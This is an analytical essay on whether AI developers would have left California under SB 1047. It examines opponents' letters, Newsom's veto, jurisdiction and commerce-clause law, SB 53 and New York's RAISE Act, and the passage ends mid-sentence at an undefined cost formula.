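# Would AI developers leave California? The innovation flight argument against state AI safety legislation

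## SB 1047 and the prediction that developers would leave

According to the innovation flight argument, a state that regulates an industry more strictly than other places will lose some of that industry's firms, staff or investment, or access to some of its products. In 2024 this became one of the main objections to California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the largest scale of computing power in use. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

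The argument was influential because so many of these companies worked in California. If the opponents were right, the state could lose jobs and tax revenue while developers kept building the same models elsewhere. But opponents rarely specified who would leave or what leaving would involve. The plausibility of their warning also depends a good deal on what the bill required.

### What the bill demanded

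The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined the models it covered by the size of their training runs. A model was "covered" if its training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning (further training) an existing one, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds each year, and the dollar thresholds would have risen with inflation.

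The duties were meant to prevent what the bill called critical harms. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did things that would be serious crimes if a person did them. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

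Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown, precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full one on request. The shutdown duty covered only training runs and copies the developer controlled, so a developer that had released a model for download did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies.

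Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, which requires what a careful company would do in the circumstances, not a guarantee. The bill listed factors for courts to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols other developers used for similarly powerful models. The developer also had to undergo an independent audit every year from 2026, provide an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report any safety incident to the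 Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one, but only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model with $100 million of training compute, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A developer that merely published its protocol late would not have faced this penalty, though the state could still have asked a court to order it to comply. The Attorney General could also seek monetary and punitive damages, for which the bill set no limit. For a company weighing a small chance of a catastrophe, those damages probably mattered more than the percentage-based penalties.

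### The letters

On 8 May 2024, ten business associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee that frontier developers were "likely to move their training activities and other operations outside of California". The Software & Information Industry Association, one of the ten, published the letter (SIIA, 2024). The associations tied this warning to their concern that companies would have to send sensitive technical information to a new state office without strong enough protection for it. At the end of the letter, they warned more generally that a hostile climate would "drive investment to other tech hubs both inside and outside the U.S."

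In June a group of free-market think tanks and advocacy organisations shifted the focus to young companies. They wrote in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) that the cost of compliance "could drive businesses out of California and discourage new startups from forming". They added that California was running a deficit and relied heavily on taxing capital gains, so even a small shift of AI start-ups to other states would hurt the state's finances.

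The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders also wrote in opposition. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quoted their claim that vague wording could "kill California tech". The sponsor's rebuttal of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), quoted them as arguing that companies outside California would escape the burden, "creating a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California".

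Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, made the fullest version of this argument in a letter on 2 August. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that American technology law usually applies once a product reaches consumers, whereas SB 1047 would bind a company as soon as it set out to train a model, even one it never sold. That would give a developer a reason to care where it does its research as well as where its customers are. Ramaswamy also argued that nothing in the bill tied its duties to doing business in California, so developers could escape them by moving out of state. As evidence that companies do move, he cited HP and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters to Texas, and Apple, which was building a large campus in North Carolina.

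That evidence is weaker than it looks. Apple's campus was an expansion outside California, not a departure from it. The newspaper article that Ramaswamy cited for HP was about its sister company, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and its headline gave the motives as saving costs and recruiting talent. Those are reasons to leave California, but they are not reactions to a product safety law.

Five days later, on 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that she saw a real risk that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California" (Lofgren 2024). She offered one precedent, Meta's decision that summer to keep an advanced model out of Europe. More broadly, she argued that the science of AI safety testing was too young to support legal duties, and that the bill pointed developers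 to standards nobody had yet written. This uncertainty is a better reason to leave than cost alone, because a duty that a court will define after something has gone wrong is harder to budget for than an audit.

OpenAI (2024) repeated Lofgren's sentence with approval in a letter of 21 August from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. It added that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", but devoted most of the letter to arguing that Congress, not a state, should regulate risks to national security.

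Two more appeals followed after the bill passed. On 30 August, the software association and the Consumer Technology Association told Newsom in SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would "inevitably lead innovators to consider doing business elsewhere". This claim is weaker than it sounds, since a company can consider moving and still stay. On 12 September, the National Venture Capital Association said in NVCA's *Request for Veto* (2024) that it expected investment to go to other technology centres in the United States and abroad.

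The bill changed considerably between the spring letters and these last ones. The version that Andreessen Horowitz attacked would have required company officers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, created a Frontier Model Division to supervise them, and allowed courts to order a company to delete a model. The final text contained none of these provisions. It required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance", added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, and exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public records requests, which partly addressed the business associations' worry about secrets. Some predictions that developers would leave had been based directly on the removed provisions. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, called the threat of perjury "a surefire way to force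 developers to flee California".

The forecasts did not become milder as the bill did. The venture capitalists' September sentence about investment going to other tech hubs, with "far reaching implications for state revenues", repeats the business associations' May sentence almost word for word, although the bill had changed substantially in between. Because the forecast stayed the same, it is weak evidence of how companies would have responded to this bill in particular. It may still be right if investors feared any state regulation of AI development.

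### Four predictions in one

Lofgren named two possible outcomes, OpenAI added a third, and the investors were mostly talking about a fourth. Each prediction can come true without the others, and different evidence bears on each.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms incorporate or base themselves elsewhere | After the law passes, frontier developers move their registration, headquarters or model training out of California, and the timing or their stated reasons point to the law | The same developers keep or enlarge their California headquarters and research teams while the law applies to them |
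| Engineers and founders move | AI staff and founders leave California faster than before, and faster than they leave comparable places | Arrivals keep pace with departures, or exceed them |
| Models are not released in California | A developer offers a model in other states and blocks Californian users, or leaves out a feature there | Californians receive new models at the same time as other Americans |
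| Investment and start-ups shrink without anyone moving | California's share of AI funding and of new AI companies falls against other states after the law | That share holds steady or rises |

The third row is by far the easiest to check. If a company blocked its newest model in Los Angeles and sold it in Phoenix, customers would notice within hours and reporters would ask why. A change of incorporation is just as visible but means less, because a company can register in another state without moving its staff or offices. A headquarters move can also mean little if the executives leave and the researchers stay.

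Shrinkage is the most difficult prediction to refute, which is a weakness in a forecast. A start-up that nobody founds leaves no record, and in a boom California's AI sector could grow quickly and still end up smaller than it would have been. Comparing the state's share with that of other states helps, since a national boom lifts them all, but the share also changes for reasons unrelated to safety law. Even so, this prediction best fits how regulation tends to work, which is by changing where new projects go rather than moving existing ones.

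Relocating a company and withholding a model also solve different legal problems. If the bill's duties depended on where a company did its work, a developer could escape them by moving its training to Texas and still sell to Californians. If they depended on doing business in California, moving would not help, and the developer would have to give up its Californian customers. Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz took opposite views on which reading was right. Lofgren's "or" covers both readings, but no single developer would have had good reason both to relocate and to withhold a model.

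Opponents often made a further prediction alongside these four, that developers would stop publishing open models, which anyone may download and adapt. Lofgren expected this to happen because developers would fear liability for what strangers did with their models. Meta made a similar complaint. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, on "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". This prediction is separate from the claim that developers would leave California, because a developer that stopped publishing its models would be withdrawing them from users everywhere. Yet it is probably the opponents' best account of how the bill could have hurt start-ups that it did not cover. Many small companies build on models that a few large ones give away, and they would lose access to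 new ones if the large companies stopped, even though their own spending was far below the $100 million threshold.

### Who made the predictions, and whether anyone promised to go

When Wiener wrote to the investors in July, no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations, so the bill covered nothing then on the market. Andreessen Horowitz listed three models above 3 × 10^25 operations, one each from Google, Meta and (by estimate) OpenAI, which indicates which companies were closest to the threshold. The firm took the list as a sign that the law would soon cover start-ups, but the 3 × 10^25 figure applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, so none of the three fell within the bill. The firm also cited a growth rate for training compute of 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a developer at 3 × 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 in about ten months.

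According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, cautiously supported it, as did Elon Musk, the founder of the AI developer xAI. Anthropic had first asked for amendments, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division. Its support weakens the claim that no frontier developer could operate in California under the bill's requirements, though it does not prove that every developer could have met them easily.

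The opponents that the bill would have covered used much more guarded language than the investors and trade groups. Google called California under the bill "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", as The Markup reported, and Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". Both companies forecast worse conditions in the state, which is closest to the prediction that investment would shrink. Among these opponents, only OpenAI wrote plainly about people leaving and about models staying out of the state, and it borrowed Lofgren's words for the point about models.

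OpenAI's letter calls OpenAI "a San Francisco-based company" and warns of departures by engineers and entrepreneurs in general, but does not say that OpenAI itself would leave. The passages that reporters quoted from Google's and Meta's letters also contain no commitment to move an office, shift a training run or block Californian users. The most specific predictions of relocation came from the trade associations, which represent many members but cannot make commitments on their behalf, and from investors, who would not have had to comply with the bill themselves.

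The missing commitments are weak evidence about companies' intentions. A company that truly planned to leave would have had a strong reason to tell the governor before he decided, since a credible threat from one large employer would have influenced him more than ten coalition letters. But executives rarely announce a move before they know what a law requires, and they may not want to alarm their staff. Still, without commitments, nobody can treat the letters as a record of plans. They contain opinions about what other people would do, from parties who wanted the bill to fail. Investors know a lot about where founders choose to start companies, but they are less able to predict where Google will train its next model.

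### The sponsor's reply and what was at stake

Wiener dismissed the prediction as a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported in August. He argued that leaving would not help developers because the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. He also said that opponents had made the same prediction about earlier laws, including the state's privacy law. "These predictions have consistently proven false," Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, his reply to Lofgren of 11 August.

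Wiener's appeal to history is useful but supports less than he claimed. Companies that stayed under a privacy law have shown that they could tolerate that law, but SB 1047 had different requirements. In his letter of 1 July, he gave what may be a stronger reply, that the largest laboratories had already publicly promised to carry out the safety tests the bill would require. If they meant to keep those promises, they would still bear much of the expense in Austin or Miami. By moving, they could hope to escape mainly the enforcement, through audits, the Attorney General and lawsuits. Wiener also wrote that at the forefront of technology "Miami and Austin are not a thing", and thought the region's attractions far outweighed any reason the bill gave developers to leave.

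The state had much to lose if he was wrong. Newsom said 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The California Chamber of Commerce, in an article carried by Publicnow, reported that a single AI-related sector had 3,496 establishments and 111,259 jobs in 2023, with $24 billion in wages that yielded roughly $1.86 billion in state income tax.

These figures allow a rough check on the think tanks' warning about marginal shifts. If 1% of that sector's jobs had left and the tax had fallen in proportion, California would have lost about 1,100 jobs and $19 million a year. A state could decide that a safety law is worth that much. But the estimate leaves out capital gains, the revenue the think tanks were worried about, which depends on a handful of very successful companies. If one frontier developer left with its shareholders, it could cost the treasury far more than an estimate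 based on its headcount. The effect on public finances therefore depends heavily on whether a small number of start-ups leave or one giant does, a distinction the letters seldom made.

### The veto

Newsom had shown some sympathy for worries about competitiveness. Earlier in 2024 he told an audience that California could end up in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated AI, though he added that the state had an obligation to lead. His remarks suggested that the threat of departures might feature in his decision.

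The prediction that developers would leave is not among the reasons Newsom (2024) gave in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected first that the bill selected models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system whether or not it was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. Finally, he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, which he thought the bill lacked.

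Newsom did not write in his veto message that companies or engineers would leave California, or that developers would keep models out of the state. He came closest when he wrote that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement" and, in closing, that he did not want to thwart the technology's promise unnecessarily. His main objections would apply equally if no developer could leave. The first even runs against the flight argument, because a law that also covered small but dangerous models would have applied to more companies. He also wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act, which would be an odd concession from someone who believed that one state's rules would drive the industry out.

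The veto message cannot show what influenced the governor privately, and months of lobbying about lost jobs and investment may well have made the veto easier. Still, the documents do not support the common account that California dropped SB 1047 because AI companies threatened to leave. No developer threatened in its letters to leave, and the governor did not give such a threat as a reason for the veto. In her statement welcoming the veto, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren called for empirical data and federal rules and did not mention companies leaving.

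Wiener introduced a narrower bill the following year, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Because SB 1047 never took effect, no one can observe how developers would have responded to its audits, shutdown duty or penalties. SB 53 provides the first direct evidence of how they behave under a Californian law on frontier AI safety, but its duties are lighter, and a company that stays under SB 53 might still have left under SB 1047.

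## Whether moving away would have ended a developer's duties

In his reply to Lofgren, Wiener said that a developer that left California would still be subject to SB 1047 unless it did no business in the state at all. If he was right, relocating alone would not have freed developers from the bill, and they would have had no motive for the exodus that the most dramatic version of the flight argument predicted.

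The bill contains no such rule. Wiener was probably right about much of the result, but for reasons outside the bill's text, and those reasons are stronger for some duties than for others.

### The missing clause

The text the California Legislature passed defines a developer as a person that "performs the initial training of a covered model", from scratch or through very large fine-tuning. A "person" is almost any private individual or organisation. Neither definition mentions California, and neither do the sections on safety duties and penalties. The state appears in the definition of critical infrastructure, which means systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, health or safety "in the state". A court could infer from this that the Legislature meant to protect people in California, but not which developers had to comply.

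Other California legislation explicitly requires a link, or nexus, between a company and the state. The state's privacy act does, and so did a climate disclosure bill that covered American companies with revenues above $500 million if they did business in California. National Law Review's *California Greenhouse Gas Emissions Bill Advances Despite Substantial Opposition* noted that the bill left "doing business" undefined and raised the question of whether it conflicted with the constitutional limits on state regulation of commerce. Another California law, on disclosing training data, applies to AI systems that a developer makes available to Californians. A court comparing these measures with SB 1047 could conclude that the Legislature deliberately left out an explicit nexus requirement.

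The committee analyses do not supply the missing basis. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains why the committee rewrote the definition of "developer" that June. The earlier definition covered anyone who created, owned or had responsibility for a model, but it excluded computing clusters. The committee worried that OpenAI could buy a cluster, train its next model there and claim the exclusion, so it closed the loophole by focusing the new definition on whoever trains the model. The explanation does not mention customers or location, but the change incidentally bore on both, because training became the act that made a company a developer, and training is among the easiest parts of the business to move to another state.

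When the analyses mention geography, they lean away from Wiener's reading. The Assembly committee described the proposed Frontier Model Division as overseeing the development of advanced AI "in the state". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) similarly describes it as overseeing frontier models "in California". These are passing remarks about an agency that the final bill dropped, so they would not carry much weight in court. Wiener's letter might not have carried much either, because California judges generally give little weight to one legislator's account of a bill, and he sent this one to a member of Congress rather than to the colleagues who were voting.

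Andreessen Horowitz was right that nothing in SB 1047 tied its duties to doing business in California. But it does not follow from that alone that developers could escape the duties by moving out, as the firm concluded. The bill had no geographic limit, so read literally it covered every developer in the world, including one in Shenzhen with no American customers. Courts would have had to supply a limit from general law: the rules on which companies a California court has power over, the presumption that state statutes stop at the border, and the federal Constitution's protection of interstate commerce.

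### Power over an out-of-state company

The Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047 by suing, and a court can decide a case against a company only if it has personal jurisdiction over that company. Personal jurisdiction comes in two forms.

General jurisdiction allows a court to hear any claim against a company, wherever the events took place. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court limited it to places where a company is "at home", which for a corporation nearly always means the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. Large sales in a state are not enough. Daimler, a German company, was not at home in California even though its American subsidiary was the biggest supplier of luxury vehicles to the state. For an AI company incorporated in Delaware and run from San Francisco, the headquarters creates general jurisdiction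 in California. Moving the headquarters to Texas would end that jurisdiction, but reincorporating in Texas while the executives stayed in San Francisco would not.

Specific jurisdiction is narrower. The company must have deliberately directed some activity at the state, the claim must arise from that activity or relate to it, and hearing the case there must be reasonable. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court let people sue Ford in the states where they lived and the crashes happened, although Ford had first sold their cars elsewhere. Ford marketed the same car models in those states, so the claims were related closely enough to its activity there. A Texas developer that sells Californians access to its AI model is in much the same position if the claim concerns that model.

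A company's business in California can also be too loosely related to a claim for the company to be sued there. Bristol-Myers Squibb sold large amounts of a blood-thinning drug in California, but in *Bristol-Myers Squibb Co. v. Superior Court* (2017) the Supreme Court held that people who had bought and taken the drug in other states could not sue the company there. This suggests Wiener went too far when he wrote that a company would have to give up "any business at all" in the state. Suppose a Texas company sells accounting software in Los Angeles but keeps its frontier model out of California. The software sales have little to do with a claim that the company failed to test the model, so the company might avoid such a claim by withholding only the model.

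In *Briskin v. Shopify* in April 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, largely rejected another argument available to online services, that a website open to everyone is not aimed at any particular state. A Californian who had bought clothes online with his phone alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, had put tracking software on the phone and used his data without consent. Shopify replied that it treated shoppers the same way everywhere and had not singled out California. The full court held that this did not matter, because Shopify knew it was dealing with a device in California and did so as a regular part of its business.

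An AI company with paying subscribers in California would find it hard to distinguish that case from its own. The Attorney General would probably have sued in California's courts, which do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit. But state law extends those courts' jurisdiction as far as the federal Constitution permits, so they would have faced the same constitutional question and probably found the Ninth Circuit's ruling persuasive.

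### When the conduct takes place elsewhere

A court with jurisdiction over a company must still decide whether a statute covers what the company did. California courts presume that the Legislature did not intend a law to apply to conduct outside the state (extraterritorial application) unless the law's wording, purpose or history indicates otherwise.

The leading modern case is *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona travelled around the country teaching customers to use software from Oracle, which then had its headquarters in California. The California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime law covered the full days they worked in California, even though they lived elsewhere. The instructors also sought overtime for work in other states under California's unfair competition law, arguing that Oracle had decided at its California headquarters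 not to pay it. The court rejected this claim, holding that a decision made at headquarters did not bring work in other states under the unfair competition law.

Courts can still apply a statute that does not specify where it applies, however. In *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020), the same court had to decide whether a law on wage statements covered pilots and flight attendants who did not work mainly in any one state. The law did not address the question, so the court based a test on the law's purpose. Under that test, a worker in this position is covered if California is their base for work. Judges would presumably have taken a similar approach to SB 1047, considering for each duty where a developer breaks it.

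It is fairly clear that moving away would not have ended the duties tied to release. A company in Austin that offered Californians a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have committed the prohibited act at least partly in California, so the presumption would hardly apply. The company would also have had to test the model and put safeguards in place before the launch, even though its staff would do that work in Texas.

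The duties that began before training, such as the safety protocol and the shutdown capability, are harder to apply. A company whose engineers and servers are all in Texas, and which has not yet offered the model to anyone, has done nothing connected with the model in California. If the duties do not apply to it at that point, a launch in Los Angeles a year later cannot easily put it in breach of a deadline that has already passed.

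Supporters of the bill could reasonably have replied that the Legislature wanted to prevent disasters that could begin during training, such as the theft of a model later used against California's power grid, and that it instructed courts to interpret the act liberally. A company that spends more than $100 million on computing power also nearly always intends to sell the result nationwide, so a court could treat the planned launch in California as the connection to the state. But almost any activity can cause harm in another state, and the presumption would mean little if that possibility were enough to overcome it. The developer probably has the slightly stronger argument.

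A developer might have gained little by winning that argument. The protocol required before training also described the tests needed before release, and the annual audit covered both sets of duties. A relocated company that wanted Californian customers would still have needed much of the same safety programme. It could have started some of the work later, and it might not have had to show California how it secured the model and could shut it down during training.

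### The commerce clause after the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it unduly, even where Congress has not legislated, a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause. SB 1047 treated Californian and outside developers alike, so a challenger would have had to argue that it controlled business in other states, or that its burden on interstate commerce was too heavy for its benefits.

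*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made the first argument much harder to make. California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The producers argued that a law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control how people do business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule. A company must normally meet a state's conditions for selling there, even if that means changing its production elsewhere.

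The justices divided over the second argument. Five voted to dismiss the producers' case but disagreed on why, and six of the nine would have kept some version of the test that weighs a law's burden on commerce against its local benefits. Developers could still use this test, and their case would be stronger in one respect, because a developer trains a large model once for everybody, whereas a producer can raise some pigs for California and others for Texas. But a challenge to SB 1047 on this ground would probably have failed, since the producers lost despite predicting higher costs across the national market, and preventing mass casualties is a weightier local benefit than giving sows more space.

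*Ross* does not protect every state law with effects elsewhere. The pork law regulated sales in California, and a farmer who sold only in other states could ignore it. The court distinguished *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), which concerned an Illinois takeover law that could have blocked share sales between people with no connection to Illinois. SB 1047's release duties resembled the pork law, at least when the users were Californians. Its pre-training duties were closer to the Illinois law, because they regulated developers directly and did not depend on any sale in California.

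The Legislature could have avoided much of this difficulty by prohibiting anyone from offering a covered model in California unless the developer had adopted a safety protocol before training. The developer would have had to do the same work, but as a condition of entering the California market. After *Ross*, a Texas company that wanted to enter that market would have had little ground to object.

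Even a Californian company might have been able to argue that the state could not regulate some of its activities elsewhere. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit struck down part of a California law that gave artists a 5% royalty when somebody resold their work. That part applied the royalty to sales in other states if the seller lived in California. The precedent is a reason not to assume that California can regulate everything its residents do elsewhere, though *Ross* may have weakened it.

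### The wording of SB 53 and New York's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also lacks a nexus clause. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including revenue from outside California. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, who need not be in California.

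The gap matters less under SB 53 because the bill does not require a developer to build a shutdown capability or meet any other safety condition before it starts training. It mainly requires publication and reporting. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls this a "very light-touch approach" and records that earlier drafts would have required independent audits from 2030.

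SB 53 still raises some questions about location. A large company must publish its framework once it has begun training, wherever that happens, and it may have to report an incident that hurt nobody in California. A Texas developer could object to these duties on the same grounds it could have used against SB 1047's pre-training duties. But it would be paying for a lawsuit to avoid publishing the kind of document that many large developers had already published voluntarily.

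New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, specifies its geographic reach. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The analysis notes that California's law has no equivalent limit and suggests that New York's could help the state against a commerce clause challenge. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

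Under New York's clause, the act covers a model that is either developed or deployed in the state. A company that moves its training out of New York but keeps its customers there is still subject to the act, and so is one that trains in New York and sells only in other states. The clause also applies to models rather than companies, so other business in New York would not bring an unrelated model under the law. This test is narrower than the one in Wiener's letter and easier to defend. If SB 1047 had included similar wording, Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz would have had much less to dispute about relocation.

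### Five developers

The consequences of moving depend on what a company still has in California. This section covers SB 1047 as the Legislature passed it and notes where SB 53 differs.

SB 1047 would almost certainly have applied in full to a developer that had its headquarters and researchers in San Francisco but rented servers in another state. California's courts would have general jurisdiction over the company, and its staff would write the safety protocol and decide on releases in San Francisco. The company might cite *Sullivan* to argue that training takes place where the servers are, but Oracle's instructors did the disputed work outside California, whereas these researchers would plan and supervise the training from inside it. Moving more servers out of state would therefore achieve little. Refusing to serve Californian customers would not help much either, because the ban on releasing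 a dangerous model was not limited to releases in California.

The second developer moves its headquarters, staff and training to Texas but continues to sell in California. This is the departure that opponents warned about most often. The company would have escaped general jurisdiction, but California's courts could still have heard claims about the model it sold there. It would almost certainly have remained subject to the testing and safeguard duties and to the ban on unsafe releases, at least for what it offered Californians. A court might well have decided that the pre-training duties did not apply, but the company's chances of avoiding them would have been worse if it had left a research team in San Francisco. Wiener's reply is mostly correct for this developer, because relocation would have brought only a modest and uncertain legal benefit.

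A third developer trains in Texas, has no staff in California and sells nothing there. It would very probably have been free of SB 1047. A California court would lack jurisdiction in most circumstances, and the presumption against extraterritorial application and the commerce clause protections that survived *Ross* would also shield the company. Indirect sales could still connect it to California, for example if a cloud provider resold its model to Californians under an agreement with the developer.

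Lofgren had warned that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. If, as seems likely, the law applies to any company that either is based in the state or sells there, a San Francisco company that wanted to escape it completely would have had to move its operations and also give up the Californian market for the model. Doing both would have been far more expensive than either step Lofgren described.

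A company might have tried to save money by creating a Texas subsidiary to train the model while the parent stayed in San Francisco. SB 1047 would have allowed a court to disregard the corporate structure and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged it to avoid liability unreasonably and it would otherwise frustrate the state's recovery. The Senate Judiciary Committee described the provision as a response to "corporate shell games". The provision determined who would pay for a violation, but it did not clearly impose duties on a subsidiary that had none of its own. It would have posed little risk to a truly independent company in Texas.

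The law is least certain in the fourth case, a foreign developer that posts a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) online for anyone to download. Posting them makes the model available for public use in California, as everywhere else. If the company also sells Californians access to the model on its own servers, *Briskin* gives the state a good argument for jurisdiction. If it only places free files on another company's website, it may not know who downloads them and may earn nothing from them. A court could decide either way on jurisdiction in that situation, and the Supreme Court has told lower courts to be cautious about bringing foreign defendants before them.

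Winning the case might not help California much, because a foreign company with no American assets could ignore the judgment, and foreign courts generally refuse to collect another government's penalties. The developer could not reliably keep the model from Californians, because anyone who had downloaded the weights elsewhere could repost them. Opponents could fairly say that SB 1047 would have been easier to enforce against companies with offices and customers in the United States than against foreign rivals. But an American company could not gain the same protection by moving from San Francisco to Austin, because California could still collect a valid judgment there.

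The last developer is in California and uses its model only inside the company, perhaps to write software or help with research. Withholding the model from customers would not have ended its duties. SB 1047 required testing and safeguards before a developer used a model "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of it. The developer also had to send the Attorney General a compliance statement within 30 days of first using the model that way, although the annual statements were due only while a model was in commercial or public use. SB 53 is lighter but also covers internal use. A large developer that keeps a model to itself need not publish a deployment report, but it must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

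Moving probably would have ended this last company's duties. If it had moved the model and the people using it to Texas, neither sales nor staff would have connected that model with California. It might even have been able to serve Californians with a smaller model trained to imitate the large one (distillation). SB 1047 covered modified copies of a large model, but a separately trained imitation is not obviously a copy. New York's original bill covered distilled models, MultiState reports, but the final version leaves them out. Avoiding SB 1047 in this way is the clearest legal advantage a move could have offered, and opponents said little about it.

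### Federal challenges and preemption

Developers could also escape a state law without moving if federal law displaced it, which is called preemption. SB 1047 and SB 53 both provide that they do not apply to the extent that federal law preempts them, but these clauses add little because the Constitution already makes valid federal law supreme. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's, if the federal standard is roughly as strict or stricter.

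On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department announced its AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. Under the order, states whose laws the administration considered onerous could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed officials to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws.

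The order did not cancel SB 53 or any other state law, because a president cannot preempt a state statute by order alone. Preemption requires an act of Congress or an agency regulation that Congress has authorised. The task force can ask a court to strike down a state law, but it needs a legal ground, and *Ross* has weakened the most obvious one. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and the final amendments three months later, so the threat did not stop a second state from following California.

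The First Amendment may offer challengers a better argument. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish information, and the Constitution limits a state's power to compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that its views on catastrophic risk are just as contestable. California would answer that SB 53 requires factual information about the safety of a product and lets each developer describe its own approach. The outcome is hard to predict, but it would not depend on the developer's location. A company in San Francisco would benefit from a successful challenge as much as one that had left.

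Congress had not passed a general preemption of state laws on frontier AI by late March 2026, when New York completed its law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. Supporters of preemption then failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill in December.

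The prospect of federal preemption gives developers a reason to stay in California. Moving a headquarters is slow and expensive, and a company that kept its Californian customers would escape only some of the state's duties. A federal statute could remove all of them without a move. A developer that disliked California's rules would therefore gain more from lobbying in Washington than from moving to Texas, at least while it believed that Congress might act.

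## When withholding a model from California would pay

Moving away would not have freed a developer from SB 1047 while it kept selling to Californians, so a company determined to escape the law would have had to give up those customers. It could work out whether that was worthwhile by comparing what it would save with what it would lose. Withholding a model pays if

**A + L > M + B + N**

where each letter stands for an amount of money per year:

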